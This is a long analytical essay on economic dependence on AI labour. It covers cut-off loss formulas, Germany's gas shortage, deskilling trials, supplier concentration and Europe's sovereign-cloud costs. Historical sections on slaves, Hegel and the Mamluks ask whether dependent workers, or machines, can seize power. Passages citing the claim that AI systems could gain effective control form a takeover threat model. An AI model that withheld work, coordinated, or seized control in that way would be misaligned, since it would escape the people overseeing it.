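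Clayton and colleagues' full measure also includes domestic alternatives, which for automated labour are most obviously people. Suppose 30% of spending on this work still goes to people and the rest goes to machines, 95% of which are controlled by one company. Clayton and colleagues treat domestic goods as poorer substitutes, with half the elasticity. If the same is true of people, the elasticity between people and machines is 1.5, and a cut-off reduces output by 17% instead of 26%. Even a company that controlled every machine could then destroy only 38% of output, compared with 100% under the simple formula. The leased town would also have alternatives, since it would still have its old tractors and paper records.

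The Cobb-Douglas assumption probably understates the losses. If automated labour is as hard to replace with other inputs as electricity is, its share of spending will rise after a cut-off. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between automated labour and everything else, instead of 1, losing the supplier with 95% would reduce output by 33%, and losing the one with 99% would reduce it by 51%.

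### Why the last few points of market share matter most

In the formula, the loss depends on the other suppliers' combined market share. Each time that share halves, output after a cut-off falls by another 6.7%. A supplier that grows from 98% to 99% of the market halves its rivals' share, from 2% to 1%, so it gains as much power as it did by growing from nothing to 50%.

When a supplier cuts off its buyers, they have only what its rivals can supply. Rivals with half the market would need to double their sales to replace it, and rivals with 1% would need to grow a hundredfold. The formula assumes that they can do this without raising their prices. Few firms could grow a hundredfold on those terms, so the formula is least reliable for near-monopolies and very likely understates their power.

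Hirschman's index of market concentration understates how much more harm a cut-off does as a supplier nears monopoly. When a supplier with one small rival goes from 90% to 99% of the market, the index rises by about a fifth, from 0.82 to 0.98, while the loss from a cut-off rises by about three quarters, from 21% to 37%.

A small rival is valuable by the same arithmetic. If another lessor has 10% of the market, the main supplier's threat is worth 21% of output, far less than if the main supplier had the whole market. The small lessor's own threat is worth about 1%, so most of the power the main supplier loses does not pass to its rival. Clayton and colleagues make this point about finance, where an alternative provider with a tenth of the market would let many countries withstand American pressure without exposing them to Chinese pressure.

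A *chokepoint* is an input that is hard to replace and mostly supplied by one party or alliance. Finance is one, even though it accounts for only about 5% of spending in the average country. The United States and its allies provide more than 80% or 90% of many countries' imported financial services, and other financial services are poor substitutes.

### When suppliers are hard to replace

The result also depends heavily on σ. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods and 1.78 for finance. In the example above, losing a supplier with 95% of the market would reduce output by 11% if σ were 6, and by 54% if it were 1.78. As σ approaches 1, even small suppliers can do serious damage by leaving. At a σ of 1.1, a company with a tenth of the market could reduce output by 19%.

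When σ is 1 or less, production needs something from every supplier, so losing any one of them brings output to zero. The formula does not apply below 1, where it would wrongly show output rising. Surgery, for example, needs both a surgeon and an anaesthetist, and extra surgeons cannot replace a missing anaesthetist.

These results are too extreme to take literally, since people facing ruin usually find some way to manage without a missing input. Clayton and colleagues suggest using models in which substitution becomes easier in such cases. One can also consider the loss of only part of the supply, as Germany had to in 2022.

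### Germany without Russian gas

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was getting about 55% of its gas from Russia. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that an embargo could destroy the entire economy. On 7 March a group of economists including Benjamin Moll and Moritz Schularick predicted that an immediate cut-off would reduce German output by 1–3% in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6–12%.

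*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) explains the disagreement with a simple model. Gas accounted for about 1% of national spending. If nothing could replace any of it, a 20% fall in gas supply would reduce output by 20%, because a fifth of the country's workers and machines would be idle. An elasticity of just 0.05 between gas and other inputs would reduce the loss to 2.7%, and an elasticity of 1 would reduce it to 0.2%. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on whether substitution is very hard or impossible. It also depends on gas's share of spending, unless the elasticity is zero. If gas had accounted for 2% of spending, the loss at an elasticity of 0.05 would have been 4.5%.

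The forecasters also used a model with 30 industries in each of 40 countries, in which a gas shortage could cause a shortage of glass, then of medicine bottles, and so on. As a rough check, they assumed that gas imports fell by 30% and that spending on them rose from 1.2% to 4.8% of the national total. Under these assumptions, Baqaee and Farhi's correction gives a loss of about 1%.

Russia began cutting the flow of gas through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped it at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20% less gas than in previous years. Industry used 26% less and households 17% less. Other countries replaced much of the Russian supply. German production fell by up to 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass, but industrial production as a whole declined only slightly. GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, although it shrank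 by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

Industry leaders were right that many plants could not run without gas. But a factory that could no longer make ammonia from gas could import ammonia instead, and its customers could carry on. Moll and colleagues collected 36 examples of adaptation, including a glassmaker that switched its furnaces to fuel oil. Even if no single plant can replace an input, an economy can replace some of it by changing which plants produce and what it buys abroad.

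The evidence counts strongly against the gloomiest forecasts but does not confirm the 1–3% figure, because nobody can observe how Germany would have done with Russian gas. Moll and colleagues, two of whom were defending their own forecast, acknowledge this but argue that a 12% loss would imply that the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%, which is absurd. This argument is weaker against a loss of 4% or 5%.

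The actual cut-off also came months later than the one in the forecast, and Germany kept filling its gas stores until then. Moll and colleagues calculate that if the cut-off had come at the end of March and consumption had been the same, the stores would still have been about 25% full after the winter, instead of 65%. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the forecast held up, but gives much of the credit to good policy. Such models assume that prices can rise and give people a reason to save gas, but a government could have prevented that.

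In the spring of 2022, the German government kept buying Russian gas because it feared that stopping would cause an economic catastrophe. It was also widely seen as holding back on sanctions and support for Ukraine, partly for fear that Russia would cut off the gas in retaliation. Moll and colleagues think the government probably overestimated Germany's dependence. The power of a threat depends on what the target believes it would lose, so Russia may have had more power over Germany before the cut-off than the eventual damage would suggest.

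### Western financial power over Russia

In an earlier version of *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) applied their measure to Russia's use of foreign banks, insurers and payment systems. After Western countries imposed sanctions over its seizure of Crimea in 2014, Russia began preparing for harsher ones and built its own system for sending messages between banks. The researchers used World Trade Organization and OECD estimates of Russia's financial services imports to calculate how much Russia would lose if the United States and its allies withdrew those services.

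The allies' share of these imports held steady at about 94% before 2014 and fell to 84% by 2021, while China's share rose from 0.55% to 6.2%. The researchers estimated that Western financial power over Russia roughly halved as a result. In the simple cut-off formula, the fall in the allies' share reduces the loss by only about a third. Russia was also spending less on foreign finance overall, which reduced the loss further.

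The 2026 version of the paper draws much more cautious conclusions, because different ways of compiling the data give different answers. Two of the series show the allies' share falling, though to different levels. In Russia's own reports, the share drops after 2014, recovers and then falls to zero, perhaps because Russia stopped reporting. The OECD's input-output tables show the share staying almost stable. Clayton and colleagues still think it likely that Russia became less dependent, but call the evidence inconclusive. Some of the trade is hard to assign to a side. Cyprus, which counts as part of the Western alliance, became a much larger supplier over the same years, and the European Union has worried that Russians control some Cypriot financial institutions.

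This estimate is calculated from the formula, and nobody has measured the loss it describes, whereas the German forecast could be compared with later events. Clayton and colleagues suggest that reduced dependence might partly explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a muted effect. That fits their estimate, but Russia's large income from oil and gas could also explain it.

### Dependence in the first weeks and in later years

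Buyers depend most on a supplier immediately after a cut-off. In the table above, losing a supplier with 95% of the market reduces output by 59% until buyers can move their spending, and by 26% afterwards. If moving it took three months, the loss over the first year would be about 34%.

The elasticity also rises with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. A glassmaker cannot convert a gas furnace overnight but may manage it in a few months. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies which find that, over a few years or less, elasticities between different kinds of input are well below 1 and sometimes close to zero. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) emphasises that Hulten's formula describes an economy that has finished adjusting. In the paper's example, a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10% less productive, and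 output ends up 2% lower, though it could fall much further during the adjustment.

Clayton and colleagues likewise measure the medium run and leave out the first weeks. For automated labour, those weeks may be the most dangerous. Germany had gas in storage and a summer to prepare, but a town cannot store nursing. If the clinic's machines stop, patients may die within days, and the council may give in to a demand it could easily have resisted for a year if it had got through the first month.

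### What it would take to measure dependence on AI labour

The formula needs three numbers, and none is available in usable form for AI labour. The surveys of AI use in American firms do not record how much each firm pays each supplier, or what the firm would do if the service stopped.

The share of spending, α, should include subscriptions, fees for AI agents and the yearly cost of robots and computers that firms own. Clayton and colleagues take their spending shares from trade statistics and from the OECD's input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another. Those tables divide the economy into about 50 industries, none of which is automated labour, and the latest year they cover is 2022. Spending on AI agents falls somewhere within software and business services, where it is mixed with spending on people's work.

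Measuring the supplier's share, ω, requires knowing who can stop the work. If a hospital buys its scheduling, billing and diagnostic software from three firms, but all three products run on one developer's model, that developer can stop them all. The trade data also miss indirect dependence. The estimates of Chinese power, for example, leave out Chinese parts in goods that Vietnam exports. Measuring ω properly would require tracing each service back through the model and the data centre to the chips, and calculating a separate share at each stage.

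The elasticities are the hardest numbers to find. The calculation needs one between rival AI suppliers, one between machines and people, and ideally one between automated labour and everything else. Elasticities are notoriously hard to estimate even for ordinary trade, and the result depends heavily on them. If α is 0.2 and a supplier has 85% of the market, a cut-off reduces output by 7% when the elasticity σ is 6 and by 53% when it is 1.5.

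One might estimate σ between suppliers from how much a manufacturer's costs rise when it loses some of them. Baqaee describes a study in which he and his colleagues measured this using Belgian value-added tax returns, which record sales between firms. For every 1% of suppliers lost, a manufacturer's unit costs rose by about 0.3% and were still higher three years later. If that 1% is a share of spending, the cut-off formula implies a σ of about 4.3.

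If researchers had records of which firms buy from which AI developers, they could follow those firms through outages, price rises and the withdrawal of old models. Short outages would show how much firms lose in the first hours, but only a long interruption would show how well they adapt. Organisations could also run drills in which they stop using a supplier for a week and record what stops working. These drills would reveal little about a general cut-off, however. A hospital that loses its supplier alone can borrow staff and software from its neighbours, but in a general cut-off the neighbours would need them too.

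## How alternatives disappear and how they can be restored

When the leased town signed its first contract, the company could have extracted at most $20 million a year by threatening to leave, because the town could still make $60 million of its $80 million without the machines. Ten years later that limit is $35 million. The machines are no better and the fee is the same, but the company has more power because the amount the town could make without the machines has fallen by $15 million.

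### How each adoption can force the next

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this kind of decay feeds on itself. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Firms that let AI guide their decisions outpace firms that refuse, so the others must follow or lose their customers.
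2. Once AI-run operations set the pace, people need more AI just to keep up. AI systems that began by writing emails go on to supervise departments and manage supply chains.
3. People lose the skills they would need to take the work back.
4. Infrastructure and markets come to rely on AI so heavily that switching it off would cut off people's livelihoods.

Nobody decides to give up control, and every step saves time or money, as in the first of Kaczynski's two futures. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to armies, since an army without AI would be outmatched.

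Competition can eliminate the alternatives to automated labour even if nobody wants that result. Suppose two farms sell wheat to the same mill. If one leases machines and cuts its price, the other must do the same or close. Once both have machines, neither has an advantage, bread is cheaper, and both depend on the lessor. A farmer who regretted the change could not go back alone, because the neighbour would undersell him.

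This pressure is much weaker where there is no competitor. A land registry has no rival to undersell it, so a council can keep clerks there if it is willing to pay them. The last step of the argument is the weakest. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the AI systems end up with effective control, but whoever can threaten to switch them off may have it instead. Hendrycks and colleagues offer no data for the cycle, so its middle steps have to be checked against other evidence.

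### Whether people lose skills when they work with AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it. They compared the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers the 1,443 examinations carried out without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards.

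If AI caused that drop, the doctors were missing adenomas in about six more patients per hundred. But nobody assigned the examinations at random, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

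| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a modest loss of skill, but not one as large as the Polish study found. The two teams counted different growths, so this comparison is inexact.

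Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may fade once the software has gone. The Norwegian design is closer to what a town would face in a cut-off. It has its own weaknesses, however. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the experienced doctors had worked with the software for only months.

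These doctors already had the skill, whereas Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning one. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used, and randomly assigned half an AI assistant that could write the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference (4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%). That group had not finished the tasks significantly faster on average, partly because some members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

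The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people would need most when a machine goes wrong. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them.

The way people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four programmers who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, and two who generated code and then asked questions until they understood it scored 86%. The groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the high scorers may have been keener to learn.

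Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping people away from AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter did, despite explicit warnings. They had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings to get a group that worked without AI.

### What short studies cannot show about a society

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews other trials, with mixed results. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students, an ordinary AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and caused no detectable loss on the exam. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an AI assistant improved scores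 on a later test taken without it, mostly for those who had used it to explain concepts.

Fan concludes that the evidence does not show whether AI is eroding skills across a society. The trials measure what people can do alone, but have at most about a thousand participants. AI companies' usage data cover millions of conversations, but they record only what people did with AI, and mostly describe people who already have the skills. Hardly anyone has linked a person's use of a general AI assistant to what that person can later do without it.

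A society can also lose a skill without any individual forgetting it. Suppose the clinic starts with 100 nurses and 5% of those left retire or move away each year. If the town trains nobody, 60 will remain after ten years and 36 after twenty. Those 36 might test as well as ever, but the town would have fewer people able to teach the next generation, so rebuilding the skill would take longer the later it began.

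Hiring and training may therefore matter more than any change in how well doctors spot polyps. Fan cites economic models in which automating entry-level tasks removes the work that teaches juniors skills nobody can write down. Early figures on junior hiring, including the gap for young workers in exposed occupations, fit those models, but firms also cut junior jobs for other reasons. A firm also has little reason to train people as a precaution, because it would pay the whole cost while everyone who might need a nurse during a cut-off would share the benefit.

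### How manual fallbacks close

When automated labour is cut off, skilled people can do little to replace it if their employer has scrapped the hand-operated valves, paper forms and spare tractors they would need. This matters most for services that cannot stop. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that AI is becoming essential to running US energy grids, transport and communications networks, and that operators are adopting it faster than they can guard against its risks. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in during a failure or to reverse course later.

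Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues want operators to build in safeguards now, because they think changing course later will be prohibitively expensive.

They also note that the dependence is mutual, since AI needs power, water and telecommunications. A utility could therefore withhold something an AI company needs. But the two could also fail together. If a grid operator needed AI to restart the grid after a blackout, and the data centre running that AI had no other source of power, each would need the other to start first.

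How far infrastructure operators have already shut down their fallbacks is unknown. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK AI Security Institute to find out. The researchers warn that loss of skills and reliance on a few vendors may build up gradually and go unnoticed until something breaks. Most operators buy AI instead of building it, according to techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, so one developer's decision could affect many of them at once.

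A small example came on 2 June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude models had a major worldwide outage. Thoughtworks' *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026) recounts jokes about engineers having to write code again. Thoughtworks, which advises firms on such problems, suggests that a team whose output halves when its coding assistant goes down has probably neglected its documentation and training.

### How concentrated the supply is

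Nine companies control about 70% of the market for AI computing hubs, according to an Oxford University report cited by GZERO Media. American companies run 87 of these hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The United States and China together control 90% of the world's computing power for AI.

How serious this is depends on who might make the threat. A customer who fears one American company can turn to several others, but switching between them gives no protection from the American government, which could give orders to all of them.

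Cloud computing, the renting of computers and software over the internet, is even more concentrated in Europe. Xataka's *Bruselas quiere depender menos de la nube estadounidense* reports a European Commission estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than 70% of the market. EU companies' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Leaving a provider is hard even when another is available. A bank's software may use databases and login systems built for one provider's cloud, so to switch, the bank would have to adapt and retest its programs as well as copy its files.

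Concentration could also rise suddenly. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that if AI investment collapsed, as railway investment once did, dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals unless regulators acted first.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue, however, that AI is not a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. Training a leading model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, which favours large firms. But several firms have paid to train such models and now compete, so the market has not so far behaved like a water network, where a second set of pipes would not be worth building.

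Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are another alternative. The best of them trail the strongest closed models by some months. A town that had to switch to nursing software a few months out of date would lose far less than one that had to go back to paper, and no company could withdraw a copy the town already held. The town would still need computers to run the software and robots that would accept the software's instructions.

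AI also makes some kinds of switching take much less time and labour. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes moving the Bun project, about 535,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

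These projects are a favourable case, because the engineers could check the new program against the old one and already had everything else they needed. A hospital changing suppliers may also have to replace equipment, retrain staff and get its records out of the old system. Sumner's team also relied on Claude to do the work. Easier rewriting therefore helps a customer leave one supplier as long as another supplier's AI, or an open-weight model, can do it.

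### Four ways to restore the balance

Each of Emerson's four ways of correcting a lopsided relationship can become a policy. The table applies them to the leased town, again assuming that the town and the company split the value of continuing the lease equally. The amounts are invented and given in millions of dollars a year.

| Policy | Town's loss if the lease ends | Company's loss | New fee | What the town keeps |
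|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 2 | 36.5 | 63.5 |
| Needing less: people run the offices again, so the town produces 97 with the other machines and 50 after a cut-off | 27 | 2 | 32.5 | 64.5 |
| Reserve skills: the town pays 2 to keep people trained, and could produce 52 after a cut-off | 28 | 2 | 33 | 65 |
| Second supplier: an equally good rival, with a switching cost of 10 | 10 | 2 | 24 | 76 |
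| Becoming more valuable: the town supplies electricity that would cost the company 12 more elsewhere | 35 | 14 | 30.5 | 69.5 |
| Joint bargaining: 200 towns negotiate together, and the company has only 20 others waiting | 35 | 7.4 | 33.8 | 66.2 |

The reserve costs $2 million and lowers the fee by $3.5 million, even if the town never uses it, because the company knows that the town is better able to manage alone. A council that judged the reserve only by how often the town used it would probably close it to save money, and would then pay more at the next renewal.

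Trials of learning with AI suggest some inexpensive ways to keep a reserve of human skill. A hospital could have trainees read scans before seeing the software's answer, or set the software to give hints first. It could also run some sessions without AI and record how its staff perform. These measures would only help if the hospital kept taking trainees.

A second supplier helps the town in this example most, but only if it can do the same work. A town that leases tractors from one company and nursing robots from another has two suppliers but no alternative to either. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) find something similar in *The Great Game*, which models countries that buy from both the United States and China. When the two powers sell close substitutes, they compete for influence, and the countries that buy from them can gain from having an alternative. When their products do different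 jobs, the powers tend not to contest each other's influence, and those countries may end up worse off.

Rival powers also have a reason to weaken each other's products. In the model, the United States may restrict sales of advanced chips to China partly because better Chinese AI would give other countries an alternative to American AI. A country that relies on this rivalry for its security cannot control how good the alternative remains.

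Public provision is another source of second supply. Clingendael's *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) sets out ways for Europe to build its own clouds that combine different kinds of ownership with open-source software, and some European organisations are already using such models. A public supplier protects a town from a company's threats, though the town then depends on whoever runs the public supplier. A cash payment such as a basic income would not replace a second supply, since people cannot buy nursing if the only supplier refuses to sell it.

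One approach is to become more valuable to the supplier. The advice in the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) is closest to this approach. It calls for faster permits for data centres, more electricity and easier access to capital, so that Europe gains a stronger position within the American-led supply of computing instead of withdrawing from it. The benefit lasts only while the supplier cannot easily get the same thing elsewhere, so regions gain little leverage from offering land and cheap power if every region does so.

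Joint bargaining is of limited help to the town because the company earns only $8 million a year from each town, and so can never lose more than that per town, however many bargain together. The same alliance would be much stronger against a supplier with large profits. In a related proposal, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has called on countries including India, Brazil and Canada to pool computing power and investment. Such an alliance could bargain together and could also build its own supplier.

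### What independence would cost Europe

Sovereign AI means that a country houses and controls the most important parts of its AI supply. GZERO Media reports an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025.

The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026. It would at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity by 2035, according to the Belfer Center (2026), and reduce public bodies' reliance on American suppliers. Public bodies would assess their risks and choose services at one of four assurance levels. The strictest levels would limit who may control the provider. The Commission could later extend some requirements to private firms in sectors such as banking and health. The European Parliament and member states can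 still change the text.

The Commission puts the cost of these rules at no more than €18 billion. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports that a study by the European Centre for International Political Economy puts it at €115 billion over ten years. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the study. The study's total depends heavily on how widely the strict rules apply. InfoCom's *Η Ευρώπη θέλει τεχνολογική απεξάρτηση, οι αμερικανικοί κολοσσοί προειδοποιούν* (2026) gives a range from €35.6 billion to €233 billion, and notes that the study does not count the value of greater security.

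About €79 billion of the €115 billion is for moving applications and rewriting software, work that AI has made cheaper. If AI halved that cost, the total would fall to about €75 billion. The study also counts €34 billion for higher cloud prices, which cheaper programming would do little to reduce.

Estimates for building a whole European industry are far larger. The Center for European Policy Analysis puts the cost of sovereignty in cloud computing and AI at close to $600 billion over a decade, according to GZERO Media. Its estimate for full digital sovereignty, including chip factories, is €3.6 trillion, which ITIF (2026) equates to 20% of the EU's annual GDP, or about 2% a year for ten years. Such totals rest on rough guesses. *Digital sovereignty*, for example, assumes that Europe needs 500,000 more top technology workers and must pay each an extra $50,000 a year, which adds up to $250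 billion over ten years.

Critics of the €115 billion estimate reply that dependence is expensive too. Cybernews' *US tech lobbies warn Europe* points out that Europeans already pay American cloud companies well over €11.5 billion a year, which is the study's figure spread over ten years. This comparison is weak because Europe would have to pay someone for those services anyway. The harm of dependence is what Europe might have to concede under threat, plus the damage if a threat were carried out, and none of these estimates measures it.

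The case for spending the money therefore depends on how likely a cut-off is. ECFR's *Get over your X* imagines an American president limiting foreigners' access to cloud services and AI in a dispute over European regulation, but it recommends building "just enough" capability in areas such as chips, cloud computing and AI rather than a complete European replacement. This fits the arithmetic of cut-offs, in which an alternative with a tenth of the market removes much of a supplier's power. That tenth would have to grow quickly in a crisis, so spare data centres and tested plans for moving essential services may matter more than everyday market share.

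### Why separate efforts can leave everyone poorer

Suppose ten towns share one company's software, which costs $50 million a year to maintain, so each pays $5 million. A town could run a simpler system of its own for $12 million. Six towns decide that independence is worth the extra $7 million and leave. The other four were never worried about the company, but they must now pay $12.5 million each, so they leave too because it is cheaper. Together, the ten towns now pay $120 million a year for systems that are worse than the one they shared for $50 million.

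Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". Each country that leaves a shared system makes it less useful to the rest, which gives them more reason to leave, and no country considers the harm its departure does to the others. In the most extreme version of their model, every country cuts itself off completely from the dominant supplier. They would all have been better off if the supplier had made no threats and they had built no defences.

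Each country's decision can still be sensible. In the model, a dominant supplier that can make threats leaves its customers no better off than they would be with their next-best alternative. A country therefore gains from having a better alternative, even if this makes the world as a whole poorer. Telling countries to trust the shared system would not solve the problem while the supplier could still threaten them.

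The ten towns could instead jointly maintain one spare system. It would cost $12 million a year, or $1.2 million each, and they could keep sharing the company's better software for everyday work. They would have to agree on who pays and who uses the spare system first if the company cuts off several towns at once. Europe faces a similar problem, because most of the providers able to meet the strictest proposed standards are in France and Germany, according to InfoCom. Smaller countries might have to buy from these providers at higher prices, and would then depend on their neighbours.

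The supplier can also reduce its customers' incentive to leave by limiting its own power. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant country may gain from international rules that restrict its threats, because other countries then build fewer defences. Similarly, the leasing company could deposit a year's authorisation codes with a court, which would release them if the company stopped issuing new ones. The towns would have less reason to build their own systems, but they could rely too heavily on the deposited codes. If the company cut them off, a year would be long enough to harvest one crop but probably too short to train a nurse.

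## Whether owners, states or the machines hold the power

Under Emerson's equations, the leasing company has power over the town because the town depends on it. People may one day depend on machines as heavily as the planters of the American South depended on slaves, but it would not follow that the machines ruled. In 1860 the planters depended on the work of almost four million enslaved people, who outnumbered the free population in South Carolina. The equations seem to imply that these people had enormous power, yet the planters could whip them, sell them and take away their children.

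Planters depended on enslaved people as a group much more than on any one of them. If one of a hundred field hands refused to pick cotton, the planter lost about 1% of his crop and could buy or hire someone else, while the person who refused risked a whipping or worse. If all hundred refused, it could have ruined him. Slave states therefore used patrols, travel passes and bans on meetings to stop enslaved people from organising a mass refusal.

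### What a worker needs to turn dependence into power

Workers whom others depend on need four things before they can use that dependence.

1. **Aims of their own.** They must want something the other side could give. A waterwheel that jams may ruin a miller, but it gets nothing out of him.
2. **The ability to withhold work.** They must be able to stop, slow down or do the job badly.
3. **Coordination.** Enough of them must stop together for the loss to hurt.
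4. **Protection from punishment and replacement.** The other side must be unable to force them back to work cheaply or find someone else to do it.

Enslaved people had aims, and they could withhold some labour by working slowly, feigning illness, breaking tools or hiding in the woods for a few days. They sometimes won small concessions that way. They mainly lacked coordination and protection.

In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where about nine in ten people were enslaved, rebels planned a rising across many plantations in 1791. They then kept armies in the field while France was busy with its revolution and with wars against Britain and Spain. In 1804 their leaders declared the independent state of Haiti. Sugar had made the colony very valuable to France, but the rebels won by fighting rather than by bargaining over the harvest.

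### Hegel's master and bondsman

The best-known argument that masters are the dependent ones comes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Hegel imagines two people who each want the other to recognise them as free and independent. They fight, and one submits for fear of death and becomes the other's bondsman.

In Hegel's account, the master consumes what the bondsman makes, and the bondsman acknowledges him as master. But this recognition is worth little because the master does not regard the bondsman as an equal. The bondsman shapes things through disciplined work and comes to see his own ability in them. This gives him a sense of independence that the master, who only consumes, never gets.

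This shows that a master can need the person he commands, but not that the bondsman can make the master do anything. At the end of the passage the bondsman understands himself better, but he is still working for the master on terms he did not choose. The part of the argument about consumption and skill applies well enough to the leased town, where people live on work they no longer know how to do, but the part about recognition applies only if the machines have minds that can give or want it.

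### Why being needed can make things worse

Being needed can even harm a worker. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who can spend money on "guns", their shorthand for armed guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes leaving worse. A worker who refuses the job gets

outside option − guns

and accepts if the job is at least as good as that. The employer pays a wage when the work succeeds and may punish the worker when it fails. The harder the worker tries, the likelier success becomes.

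Each extra unit of threat lets the employer cut the wage paid for success by one unit. This saves half a unit on average if the work succeeds half the time and 0.8 if it succeeds 80% of the time, so threats save more money when people work harder and succeed more often. The employer keeps adding guns until the next one would cost more than it saves.

In the model, a rise in the price of cotton makes successful work more valuable, so the employer demands more effort and buys more guns. The worker ends up worse off even though demand for labour has risen. A better outside option for the worker has the opposite effect. It makes effort more expensive to obtain, so the employer settles for less of it and buys fewer guns, because they now save less money.

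A shortage of workers can raise the price of what they produce and also improve their options elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that a shortage increases coercion only if the effect on price is larger. They use this to explain what happened in the centuries after the Black Death. Population fell across Europe, but serfdom declined in the west, where serfs could leave for the towns, while forced labour spread in the east. They think the fall in population in the east probably raised farm prices by more than it improved people's options elsewhere.

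The model assumes that employers do not compete for workers, which fits serfs tied to the land much better than programmers. Where that assumption holds, the model corrects the idea that one side's dependence is the other's power. That idea works when each side can only walk away. If one side can also use force to make leaving worse for the other, its own dependence gives it a reason to do so.

Employers can also use the law to take away workers' alternatives. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, by Dippel, Greif and Trefler, studies the British West Indies after emancipation in 1838. In its model, plantation owners lobby the government to evict and imprison people farming small plots without title, because workers with nowhere else to go will accept lower wages. The leasing company would have a similar reason to lobby against any law that let the town's mechanics bypass the company's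 codes.

### The slave soldiers who took Egypt

Some slaves did come to rule. In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought many young Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea and had them trained as cavalry. Such soldiers were called Mamluks. Their masters usually freed them after training but expected them to stay loyal.

The sultan died in November 1249, while a French crusade was advancing up the Nile. His Mamluks helped defeat it the following February. The new sultan, Turanshah, then began giving high positions to his own followers, and in May 1250 the Mamluks killed him. A Mamluk commander, Aybak, was on the throne by summer, and Mamluks governed Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

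Egypt probably depended on its farm workers at least as much as on its Mamluk cavalry, so the degree of dependence does not explain why the cavalry took over. The Mamluks had trained and lived together in a fortress on an island in the Nile, which made it easy for them to act together, and replacements took years to train. Above all, the sultan relied largely on the Mamluks to punish disobedience. He could send them against field hands who stopped work, but he had little other force to use if the Mamluks themselves disobeyed. This difference also matters for automated armies.

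### Whether AI systems meet the four conditions

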